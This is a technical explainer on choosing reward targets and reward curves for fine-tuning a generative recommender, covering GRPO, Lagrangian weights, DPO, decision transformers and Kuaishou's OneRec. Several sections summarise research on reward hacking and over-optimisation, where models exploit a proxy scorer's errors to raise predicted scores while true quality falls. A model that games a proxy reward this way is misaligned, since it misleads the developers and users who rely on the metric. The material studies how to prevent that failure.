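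The service also has to decide how to combine ratings across subscribers. Model C might give every subscriber one awful film in four, or it might give a quarter of subscribers nothing but awful films, and the overall average would be 4.0 either way. Suppose the target is that 90% of subscribers average at least 4 stars. Model C meets this target in the first case but misses it in the second, where only 75% of subscribers average that much.

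With a share target, the share of predicted ratings that reach the threshold can also differ from the share of actual ratings that do. In an example from the previous section, Joe had a 75% chance of giving a new film 4 stars or more, and his predicted rating was 4.0. If a model recommended only films like that one, all of its predicted ratings would reach 4, but only about 75% of the actual ratings would. To aim at a share of actual ratings, the service should average the predicted probabilities of 4 stars or more, which requires a predictor that gives a probability for each rating.

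### Targets and reward curves

A service can ask for the highest possible predicted rating, and training then continues until the developers stop it. It can instead set a floor, such as 4.0, and accept any predicted rating at or above it. If it sets an exact target of 4.0, a predicted rating of 4.3 is as far off as one of 3.7.

The service can also set a different target for each subscriber, such as the 75th percentile of that person's own past ratings. If Joe gives 4 stars or more to one film in ten and another subscriber, Ann, to seven in ten, a floor of 4 is strict for Joe and lax for Ann. Joe's 75th percentile might be 3 stars and Ann's 5. Kuaishou uses a top-quartile rule, described in the section on testing with real users. Percentiles work badly for people who have rated only a few films, and on a five-point scale many ratings are tied. Joe's target also rises if the recommendations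 improve and he gives higher ratings.

To train the model, the service has to turn its target into a reward for each film. The table shows five ways to do this with a target of 4.0. The saturating reward is 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (predicted − 3.5))), where 3.5 is the predicted rating of a typical recommendation by the starting model in this example.

| Predicted rating | Linear | Capped | Stepped | Squared distance | Saturating |
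|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.99 |

The linear reward suits a target of the highest possible rating, the capped and stepped rewards suit a minimum rating, and the squared distance suits an exact rating. A stepped reward is flat below the step as well as above it, so films with predicted ratings of 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 all earn 0. The saturating reward has no sharp target. It keeps rising with the predicted rating, but an increase from 4.5 to 5.0 adds much less reward than an increase from 3.5 to 4.0.

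The choice of curve also decides which of the three models is best. If the predicted ratings are accurate, their average rewards are:

| Reward | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Capped | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Stepped | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Squared distance | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Saturating | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Model C ranks last under the capped reward and the squared distance, but it beats model B under the stepped and saturating rewards. Those two rewards are flat or nearly flat at low ratings, so a one-star film gets about the same reward as a three-star film. Developers who use a saturating reward and are worried about awful films would need to add a separate penalty for them.

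All of this assumes that the service calculates the reward film by film. If it instead compares the average predicted rating with 4.0, all three models hit the target exactly. Developers often set targets for averages and enforce them with the Lagrangian method. The next section explains this method and a way to ask a model for a given rating.

### Evidence for rewards that level off

The best evidence on reward curves comes from chatbots. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, takes the reward model's score for the tuned model's answer, subtracts its score for an answer by the starting model, and puts the difference through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

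reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

The tuned model begins as a copy of the starting model, so the difference starts close to zero, where the curve is steepest. The result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained version's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% would mean no improvement.

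| Treatment of the reward model's score | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Rescaled by the running average and spread | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on the starting model's 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

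With untreated scores, the reward kept rising while the answers became far worse and more than twice as long. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits followed the running average and so rose with the scores. A fixed ceiling, like the capped reward in the film example, reduced the damage.

The researchers also shifted the S-curve to the right, which made it almost flat where training began. The model improved more slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later. This is a reason for the film service to centre the curve on what the starting model already achieves rather than on an ambitious target.

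Saturating rewards seem to do more to prevent collapse than to raise quality. Fu and colleagues found that these rewards did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training, and mainly lengthened the period in which it was safe to stop. One of the four base models they tried, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even with untreated scores. The benefit was also smaller with the group-average form of reinforcement learning described in the background section. Two of the researchers checked 200 pairs of answers by hand and preferred those from the model trained with Preference as Reward about 70% of the time, close to the language-model judge's 68.5% in that experiment. They did not check the other rewards by hand.

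None of these experiments involved recommendations, and the reward models' scores had no natural maximum. A film service that uses a five-class rating predictor already has an upper limit on its scores, because a predicted rating can never exceed 5.

### The top of the scale

A drawback of the upper limit is that if Joe gives *Titanic* 5 stars and later sees a film he likes far more, he can only give it 5 as well. In *Clipped Matrix Completion*, Teshima, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out that the ratings in standard recommendation datasets look cut off at the top for this reason. Ordinary training makes this worse by penalising any prediction above 5 for Joe's new favourite.

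Their remedy is to drop that penalty whenever the user gave the highest rating and the prediction is higher still. In a small demonstration with a limit of 10, the method reconstructed a hidden value of 15 as 14.9 from the pattern in the other entries. The method could help a service rank a subscriber's favourites. But a predicted rating of 5.8 would make little sense as a target, because nobody can give a film 5.8 stars and so the service could not check the prediction against a real rating.

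Differences between ratings near the top of the scale may also be a poor guide to quality. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) used drivers' star ratings on an online platform to predict how positive their next ten reviews would be. Under one of the rating systems, compared with drivers with 1 star, those with 3 stars scored 0.148 higher, those with 4 stars 0.199 higher and those with 5 stars 0.215 higher. The increase from 4 to 5 stars is about a third of the increase from 3 to 4, and roughly as large as its margin of error. In simulations, *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that ratings do not reliably separate the best items, and that direct comparisons between them are worth the extra resources they require. The film service could ask Joe which of two five-star films he preferred.

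A share of positive ratings has the same problem near 100%. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, give a simple formula for it. If R is the share of positive reviews, then

change in R = R × (1 − R) × change in ln(positive / negative)

At a share of 50%, the multiplier is 0.25. At 95% it is less than 0.05, so the same shift in opinion moves the score only about a fifth as far. The researchers studied the games store Steam, which in 2019 began asking players for reviews after about three hours of play. The share of positive reviews rose among players just above that threshold. Before the change, a label with fixed percentage boundaries responded to 42% of the downturns that showed up in early players' reviews. Afterwards it responded to 12%. Just below three hours, the figure went from 41% to 47%. The reviews had lost little or no information, so the label missed more downturns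 mainly because nobody had adjusted its boundaries.

There are also few ratings for checking predictions near the top of the scale. In the previous section's calibration table, only 50 of the 1,000 held-out ratings were for films predicted at 4.5 stars or more. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 50 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.28 stars, compared with 0.11 for 300 ratings.

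Finally, 4 stars may not mean the same thing next year. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that average seller ratings rose substantially in five online marketplaces. According to *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a summary by INFORMS, which published the paper, the data covered more than ten years and the rise did not come from greater satisfaction. A service with a fixed target could therefore reach it just by waiting. Ratings also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment on an online labour market, reported in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), most clients who rated freelancers with numbers gave top marks. When the scale used words instead, at most 35.8% of answers were in the highest category in every version tested.

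### Proxy points

If predicted ratings become less reliable as they rise, the service could look for the point where they stop being useful and set the target there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the proxy point, where over-optimisation begins. Its experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards.

The task was to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real one, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The procedure had three steps:

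1. Train the model to maximise one reward, without a KL penalty, and measure true quality at intervals.
2. Plot true quality against the reward and find the peak. With two rewards, fit a surface to the results of all the runs and find its highest point, because the best value for one reward depends on the other.
3. Train a new model with the peak as its target. Among the models that meet the target, prefer those that stay closest to the starting model.

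The researchers compared several forms of target. An exact value for the average reward did best, and a floor did nearly as well. With the floor, one of the two rewards exceeded its proxy point, which may explain the difference. A cap made training unstable, and a penalty for squared distance from the target also did worse. Targets 10% too low sped up progress at first but lowered final quality. Targets 10% too high also reduced quality.

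Finding the peaks took ten training runs. The researchers also tried a single run, twice as long as a normal one, during which a search method kept adjusting the targets towards the values that had worked best. This worked well and saved a lot of computing, though in at least one run the search settled on a lower peak.

They made true quality easy to measure by using an average of automatic text measures in place of human judgement. A film service would need ratings from people. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 stars between two versions of a model requires about 1,600 ratings of each. Ten versions from a single run would need 16,000. Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer for every 10,000 views, and at that rate 16,000 ratings would take more than 160 million views. Many of those views would be of recommendations from versions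 already past the peak.

A later test was less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the exact-value method to a model with 7 billion parameters. They searched for the proxy point several times and used the most cautious result. Training held the proxy close to its target, but true quality, as scored by a larger reward model, kept changing. They concluded that the proxy alone may not be enough to detect when over-optimisation begins. They were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but the result is plausible. As with models A, B and C, very different recommendations can have the same average, so a model can move from one mixture to another while the average stays the same.

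Dai and colleagues also investigated why the proxy became less reliable. The reward model agreed with the larger model on which of two answers was better about 76% of the time when the answers resembled its training data. Agreement fell to 58% for answers containing words that were very unlikely given that data, and such answers became more common as training went on.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the peak without further training runs. The paper studies best-of-n selection, in which a model makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. A larger n optimizes more strongly for the predicted score, much as longer training does. The paper's method, HedgeTune, takes one batch of outputs with both predicted and true scores, converts the predicted scores to percentiles, and calculates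 the n at which true quality stops rising.

In one experiment, the predictor was accurate except in the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher predicted scores meant worse answers. With about 50 or more attempts to choose from, a less greedy selection method gave a true score roughly 10% higher than always taking the attempt with the highest predicted score. A few errors among the top-scoring answers can therefore make the chosen answers substantially worse.

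Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, because quality could rise, fall and rise again if the top 10% of films by predicted rating were good, the top 1% bad and the top 0.1% good again. Calculating the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first peak.

### Good enough instead of best

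In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one goal, such as helpfulness, and requires only that other scores reach a minimum. It works while the model is writing, without fine-tuning.

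To show that reaching a minimum score can be enough, the researchers divided chatbot answers into six groups by their score from a reward model for harmlessness. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score further could bring little improvement.

They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher, and it met its floor for harmlessness, though the other method was more harmless. When they raised the floor, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

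GPT-4 judged all these results. The floor applied to the expected score, so an individual answer could still fall below it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation, but it does show that a floor is useful when there is something else to improve. The film service could require a predicted rating of at least 4.0 and then choose the most varied selection from the films that qualify. The predictors in the previous section had typical errors of around 0.9 stars, so the service would often lose little by choosing a film predicted at 4.2 over one predicted at 4.4.

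A model can still meet a floor by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. An irrelevant feature gives the worst output the highest reward, but the starting model produces that output only 2% of the time, so the reward looks like a good guide to quality. Optimisation then makes the worst output common.

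A floor creates the same pressure if it is too high. Suppose Joe's best films have accurate predicted ratings of 4.3, and one obscure film has a predicted rating of 4.9 but he would give it 3.0. To reach an average predicted rating of 4.5, the model has to recommend the obscure film a third of the time. Joe's actual average is then about 3.9, when it could have been 4.3. A floor of 4.3 would remove the pressure to recommend the obscure film, though the model could still recommend it.

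The opposite objection is that a low target makes recommendations worse than they could be. If the starting model's recommendations average 3.9 stars, a capped reward with a target of 4.0 leaves training almost nothing to improve, even if the predictor could reliably find films that Joe would rate at 4.3. An exact value of 4.0 for each film is worse, since it penalises the model for finding those films. Moskovitz and colleagues got good results from exact values because they had first measured where higher scores stopped helping. The right target depends on how far up the scale the predictor is reliable, which the service can find out from human ratings.

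### Choosing a target from human ratings

The service should first decide which statistic of actual ratings to improve, such as the average or the share at 4 or above. It then needs ratings that were not used to train the predictor. Volunteered ratings are a biased sample, so it is better to ask people to rate films that the starting model recommended, including plenty with high predicted ratings. With 400 ratings in a group, the margin of error for the group's average is about 0.1 stars.

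The next step is to group these ratings by predicted rating, as in the calibration table. Suppose the results match that table, except that films predicted at 4.5 or above have an actual average of 3.6 instead of 4.0. The service can now imitate tuning of different strengths by drawing several of the starting model's recommendations at random and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. The top group makes up 5% of the recommendations, so with eight draws the chance of ending up with a film from that group is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Doing the same for the other groups and averaging gives:

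| Films drawn | Average predicted rating | Average actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 4.28 | 3.81 |
| 16 | 4.47 | 3.77 |
| 64 | 4.68 | 3.62 |

The actual rating peaks when the predicted rating is about 4.3. The peak is quite flat, so a target of 4.1 would lower the actual rating by less than 0.04 stars. It would also leave more room for error, so it is probably the better choice. A target of 4.5 would be past the peak. If the service cares about the share of ratings at 4 or above, it can put that share in the last column and look for the peak in the same way.

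The service should keep some of the human ratings out of this calculation and use them to check the result, since the highest of several estimates is often high partly by luck. It also needs fresh ratings after tuning, because the tuned model may recommend films that the starting model hardly ever recommended. In this example, the full target would be an average predicted rating of 4.1, at which the service expects an average actual rating of 3.8. Both numbers apply only to this predictor and this rating question, so the service has to repeat the procedure whenever it retrains the predictor or changes the question.

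## Fine-tuning a model that picks items

Suppose the film service wants its recommendations to average a predicted rating of 4.0, and the starting model averages about 3.5. Training has to move probability from films with low predicted ratings to films with high ones. Developers can reward the model's recommendations, show it pairs of better and worse films, or train it on past outcomes and then ask for a good outcome. Only some of these methods let developers target 4.0 rather than the highest rating they can get.

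### From catalogue to training loop

The service first has to give each film an identifier. With 5,000 films, it could add one token per film to the model's vocabulary. Kuaishou can't do this because it has billions of videos. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company instead gives each video three codes, like those in the background section. A network turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into 8,192 groups with similar numbers, and each video's group is its first code. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each video's numbers and clusters what is left to get the second code, and repeats this for the third. The first code therefore stands for a broad category and the later ones for finer distinctions. Developers call such codes semantic identifiers.

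Shared codes let a model apply what it has learned about one film to similar films, including films nobody has watched yet. But if another shipwreck romance shares two codes with *Titanic*, training that makes *Titanic* more probable also tends to make the other film more probable, whatever its predicted rating. Li and colleagues trained models with both kinds of identifier, and later sections discuss their results.

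Once the films have identifiers, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on logged histories, which gives the starting model.
2. For each user in a batch, have the current model propose a group of films.
3. Score each film with the rating predictor and convert the score into a reward.
4. Make the films with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

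Skipping step 1 doesn't work. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) explains that a general language model would almost never produce a suitable item by chance, so it would get no useful feedback. *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) points out that the later steps, unlike imitation, train the model on identifiers it has generated itself, including its failures, under the same conditions as in real use.

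### How far the probabilities have to move

With β as the weight of the KL penalty, training tries to maximise

average predicted rating − β × KL(tuned ‖ start)

The best possible solution has a simple form. If moving a little probability from one film to another could still improve the total, training would not be finished. At the optimum, predicted rating − β × ln(tuned / start) must therefore be the same for every film, which gives

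tuned probability = starting probability × exp(predicted rating / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model chooses between four films for Joe. The table shows the solution for three values of β.

| Film | Predicted rating | Start | β = 2 | β = 0.85 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 40% | 29% | 17% | 3% |
| B | 3.5 | 30% | 28% | 22% | 8% |
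| C | 4.0 | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| D | 4.8 | 10% | 18% | 34% | 70% |
| Average predicted rating | | 3.53 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 4.49 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.16 |

Reaching a predicted rating of 4.0 takes a β of about 0.85. Film D, which the starting model recommended least, then rises from 10% to 34% of recommendations. At a rating of 4.49, the divergence is four times as large as at 4.0, and film D makes up 70% of recommendations.

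The result depends heavily on the prediction for film D. If Joe would really give it 3.0 stars and the other three predictions are right, his actual average rating is 3.35 at the start, 3.38 when the predicted average reaches 4.0, and 3.23 when it reaches 4.49. The model would meet its target with almost no benefit to Joe.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a film with zero probability stays at zero however high its predicted rating. It also uses the same β for every subscriber, so the average predicted rating for some subscribers can be far below 4.0 even when the overall average reaches it. A real model uses the same parameters for all users and films, so training only approximates the formula's solution.

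### Group-relative policy optimisation

The most common way to carry out steps 2 to 5 is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that earlier sections described without naming. For each film in a group, GRPO calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the earlier example, Joe's four films had predicted ratings of 4.6, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.3. Their average is 4.0 and their standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.42, −0.21 and −1.48. Training raises or lowers each film's probability in proportion to its advantage. When an identifier has several codes, every code gets the same advantage, as *More Than a Score* (2026) sets out. If the model picks the right category and then the wrong film, the code for the category is penalised as much as the last code.

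A rule called clipping limits each update. For a limit ε, training maximises the smaller of these two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and (ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

The ratio is a token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model proposed the group. With ε = 0.2, if a good film is represented by a single token with a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 12% until the model proposes a new group. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty.

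GRPO uses the group's average reward to estimate what reward to expect, so it doesn't need a value model, the second network that other reinforcement learning methods train for this purpose. It works with any score, including the capped and saturating rewards from the previous section, but the rewards within a group must differ. Many researchers give a reward of 1 if the model names the item that the user chose next and 0 otherwise. If no answer in a group names that item, every reward is 0, so *ReCast* (2026) questions the usual assumption that every group contains something to learn from. Predicted ratings mostly avoid this problem, but it can still occur with a stepped reward, when all the films in a group fall below the step.

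Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Predicted ratings of 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.99 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of a hundredth of a star, which is surely noise, affects training as much as a real difference would. The division also means that β no longer means what it did in the table, and the service can't calculate in advance which β leads to 4.0. *MLLMRec-R1* (2026) subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

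In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO on data from the shopping site JD, with 50 proposed products per user. The reward was a click probability from the site's existing ranking model, not a star rating. They compared the starting model with three ways of using this reward.

| Training | Hit rate at 10 | Invalid identifiers |
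|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (the starting model) | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO alone | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO plus supervised training, fixed mix | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| GRPO only on selected examples, plus supervised training | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the predicted click score of the top ten products from 0.198 to 0.216 but made the model worse at finding what people went on to choose. The ranking model's scores may explain this. When the researchers sorted 50 candidates by those scores, the product the user chose ranked only half a place higher on average than in the recommender's own order. But it moved up 11 places when the recommender had placed it outside its top third.

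The method therefore uses the reward only for examples that pass two tests. The recommender must have placed the chosen product outside its top third, and the ranking model must place that product in its top third while putting five products proposed for other users near the bottom. In the analysis, about 12% of examples passed, and the rest got only supervised training.

Because the selection uses the product that the user chose, some of the gain in hit rate results from the selection itself. A live test is better evidence. The selective method raised product page views by 0.43%, while the fixed mix had no clear effect, although the two tests ran in different weeks. A film service could do something similar by using the predicted rating only where the predictor rates films that a subscriber is known to like above films picked for other people.

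### A weight that adjusts itself

Instead of searching for the right β, the service can state the target directly: stay as close as possible to the starting model, provided that the average predicted rating is at least 4.0. The Lagrangian method turns this into a quantity that training can maximise:

λ × (average predicted rating − 4.0) − KL(tuned ‖ start)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on the predicted rating. After each round of training, the software adjusts it:

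new λ = λ + step size × (4.0 − average predicted rating), but never below 0

λ rises while the model is below the target, which gives the predicted rating more weight, and falls when the model is above it. With Joe's four films, a step size of 1 and enough training after each adjustment, λ goes from 0 to 0.47, 0.77 and 0.95 and settles near 1.18. That is 1 divided by 0.85, so this method gives the same probabilities as the β in the table. The service only has to set the target, and λ adjusts again if the predictor or the catalogue changes.

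λ may not settle. The model changes gradually, so λ keeps rising while the model catches up, the average predicted rating overshoots the target, λ falls again, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a simple mathematical case in which such swings grow instead of dying out. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the versions produced during training approaches the solution, but a service deploys the last version. Li, Ju and Shroff propose basing each adjustment on a forecast of the next one, which dampens the swings. They prove that the last version then reaches the solution if training can set every probability freely, and comes close to it if a neural network has to approximate the probabilities.

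The proof assumes that some model exceeds the target by some margin. The film service should check this before training. If it set a target average of 4.9 for Joe's four films, no mixture of them could reach it, and λ would keep rising until the model recommended only film D.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on keeping chatbots harmless, replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the model misses its target. For Joe's films, a penalty weight of 1 would leave the average at 3.92, and any weight above 1.18 would bring it to exactly 4.0. The fixed penalty removes one source of swings, but the developer has to guess a large enough weight.

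For an exact target, λ must also be able to go below zero, so that training pushes the average down when it is too high. The conversation experiments in the previous section, which used exact targets, kept λ between −1 and 1 with a smooth curve. Dai and colleagues found that the curve made λ change too slowly, so it stayed high for too long after the model had met the target. They clipped λ at those limits instead.

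### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward during training. It starts from the solution of the KL-penalised objective, rearranged to give the predicted rating:

predicted rating = β × ln(tuned / start) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for all of Joe's films, so it cancels out when we subtract one film's rating from another's. The tuned model's own probabilities are then enough to express how much better one film is than the other. For each pair, training minimises

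−ln σ( β × [ ln(tuned / start) for the preferred film − ln(tuned / start) for the rejected film ] )

where σ is the sigmoid curve from the previous section. Suppose Joe gave one film 5 stars and another 2, and the starting model gave each a probability of 10%. If training raises the first to 20% and lowers the second to 5%, then with β = 1 the model implies an 80% chance that Joe prefers the first, up from 50%.

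The service can build such pairs from real ratings, which keeps the predictor's mistakes out of training. *SPRec* (2024) lists not needing a complex reward model as one of DPO's advantages for recommendation. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) adds that DPO is simpler to implement and avoids the instability of reinforcement learning. But pairs from real ratings are scarce because subscribers rate few films.

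A pair also records which film was better but not by how much, so 5 stars against 4 counts the same as 5 against 1. DPO therefore has no built-in way to target an average predicted rating of 4.0. The service could label films predicted above 4.0 as preferred and those below as rejected, but it would still have to monitor the average predicted rating during training and stop when it reached 4.0. If every pair ranks film D above film A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, so training never converges on its own.

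Recommendation data can also include several liked and several disliked items for one user. If Joe liked three films and disliked five, they form 15 pairs, which DPO treats as separate pieces of evidence. Researchers have extended DPO to ranked lists, but *Mult-DPO* (2026) argues that the existing extensions do not properly represent several liked and several disliked items together.

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred film becomes less probable, as long as the rejected film's probability falls faster. The lost probability may go to codes that belong to no film. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) adds the ordinary supervised loss to the DPO loss to keep outputs valid.

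DPO normally compares the tuned model with a fixed starting model, which is awkward for a service that retrains continuously. In Kuaishou's questionnaire system, described earlier, Li, He and colleagues used DPO in a ranking model that is not a language model. They replaced the fixed starting model with the part of the network that learns from questionnaire answers, which keeps changing along with the rest of the network.

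Developers can also build pairs from a model's scores. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Kuaishou's system that did this for 1% of its training examples. The recommender generated 128 lists of videos for a user, a reward model scored them by predicted watch time, likes and similar behaviour, and the highest- and lowest-scoring lists became the pair. Raising the share to 5% took five times the computing power and brought little extra benefit.

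In a live test on 1% of the main page's traffic, the recommender raised total watch time over the existing system by 1.21% without DPO and by 1.68% with it. The offline gains looked larger, and the highest predicted probability of a like per user nearly doubled, from 0.066 to 0.120. But the model that made those predictions had also chosen the training pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that likes remained a weakness in live use.

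### Asking for a good outcome

Another approach trains the model to predict each logged choice from the user's history and a label recording what happened afterwards, rather than to maximise a reward. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the label of a good outcome. The best-known model of this kind is the Decision Transformer, whose label is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that point on. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer*, built a version that takes two requests, one for the sum of the user's ratings over the next several items and one for variety.

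One trained model can serve many target ratings. If the service decides to aim for 4.2 instead of 4.0, it can change a number in the input without retraining the model.

Gao and colleagues show with Bayes' rule what such a model learns:

probability of a film given the request = logged probability of the film × P(outcome given the film) / P(outcome)

Suppose people like Joe chose films A, B, C and D in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of cases, and gave them 5 stars 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of the time. When the service asks for 5 stars, the model recommends the films with probabilities of 17%, 25%, 25% and 33%. These are close to the probabilities from a β of 0.85, and if the predicted ratings in the earlier table are right, Joe's average rating will be about 4.0. It is below 5 because asking for 5 stars only makes the model favour films that have tended to get 5 stars.

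The model is also limited to reweighting what is in the log. If the log contains few long runs of well-liked films, the model has few examples to imitate when someone requests one. Gao and colleagues therefore added artificial histories, some of which continued with the user's highest-rated films.

Kuaishou uses the approach with watch time instead of ratings. *CRM* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that selects candidate videos for a later ranking stage. The model learns to predict the next video from a user's history and how long the user watched that next video. In use, the system sets the target watch time to either the average or the maximum for the user's last 32 videos.

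Asking for the average increased video views, likes and comments but barely changed total watch time. Asking for the maximum increased watch time but favoured longer videos and could reduce views and likes. The company now chooses between the two requests at random for each visit. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.372% in the main app and by 0.457% in Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app.

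The tendency towards longer videos shows a weakness of the method. A long watch time can mean that the user loved the video or that the video was long, and the model learns both. Asking for high ratings has a similar flaw, because a run of 5-star ratings may come from good films or a generous rater.

### An audit of the request

*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, August 2026) examines whether changing the requested return changes the recommendations in the intended way. Wang trained small Decision Transformers on 25 million MovieLens ratings and 49 million ratings from the anime site MyAnimeList. The models used a user's last 20 interactions to predict the genre of the next title, rather than the title itself. Each interaction was paired with its own return, the sum of the next 20 ratings.

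That design doesn't specify which returns to change when making a request. A tester can replace only the current one, which is closest to a real request, or all 20, as if every point in the user's past had led to the same outcome. Wang tried both on MovieLens, requesting the equivalent of an average of about 2.4 stars and then about 4.4 stars.

| Model and change | Change in the share of crime films |
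|---|---|
| Normal model, all 20 returns replaced | +23.6 points |
| Normal model, only the current return replaced | +1.8 points |
| Model trained with each user's returns shuffled, all 20 replaced | +2.1 points |

Nearly all of the effect of replacing all 20 depended on replacing the past ones, so a developer who did this would wrongly conclude that the request had a strong effect. On MyAnimeList, neither change had any real effect on the share of dramas, the genre Wang had chosen to track, or of any other genre.

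More crime films would be an improvement if users liked them better, so Wang also checked the ratings in cases where the predicted genre matched the one the user had actually chosen. When only the current return was replaced, the average rating rose from 3.558 stars at the low request to 3.562 at the high one. Including returns also barely improved predictions of the next genre, which were right 22.1% of the time with returns and 22.0% without. One likely reason is that the returns added little to the information the model already had. On MyAnimeList, a simple network could account for about three quarters of the variation in returns from a summary of each user's past alone.

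Wang recommends that developers compare local changes to the returns with complete ones, train one version without returns and another with shuffled returns, and check whether ratings improve. These tests are sensible and easier to run than a live experiment. However, the audit doesn't establish that outcome-conditioned recommenders fail. It used logged data and genres, and Wang picked the MovieLens example after exploring the data. It also didn't follow the original procedure, in which the model makes a series of choices and the requested return shrinks as rewards come in. At Kuaishou, where the system sets only the current watch time, the two requests did lead to different recommendations.

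### OneRec at Kuaishou

The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a system that replaced the usual series of retrieval and ranking stages with a single model that generates video codes. The model has the architecture of a language model, but Kuaishou trained it on viewing histories and had not yet connected it to a general language model.

Its reward comes mainly from the P-Score, or preference score, which Kuaishou built without asking users for star ratings. A network learns to predict whether a user will click on a video, watch it for a long time, like it and so on, and then combines what it has learned into one number between 0 and 1. Training compares this number with all the yes-or-no outcomes at once, each with its own weight. Taken literally, this makes the ideal P-Score a weighted average of the outcomes' probabilities. If three outcomes have equal weights and probabilities of 50%,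 6% and 4%, the ideal P-Score is 0.20.

A target such as 4 stars has no equivalent on this scale. Even a fixed target P-Score would be hard to interpret, because the company warns that its measurements vary between periods and compares models only within the same period. OneRec is trained towards higher scores rather than towards a target.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning run at the same time on live data. Supervised training excludes the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time. For 1% of the users in the remaining data, the model generates 512 videos, the reward model scores them, and a modified form of GRPO updates the model. Kuaishou dropped the KL penalty because supervised training already keeps the model stable.

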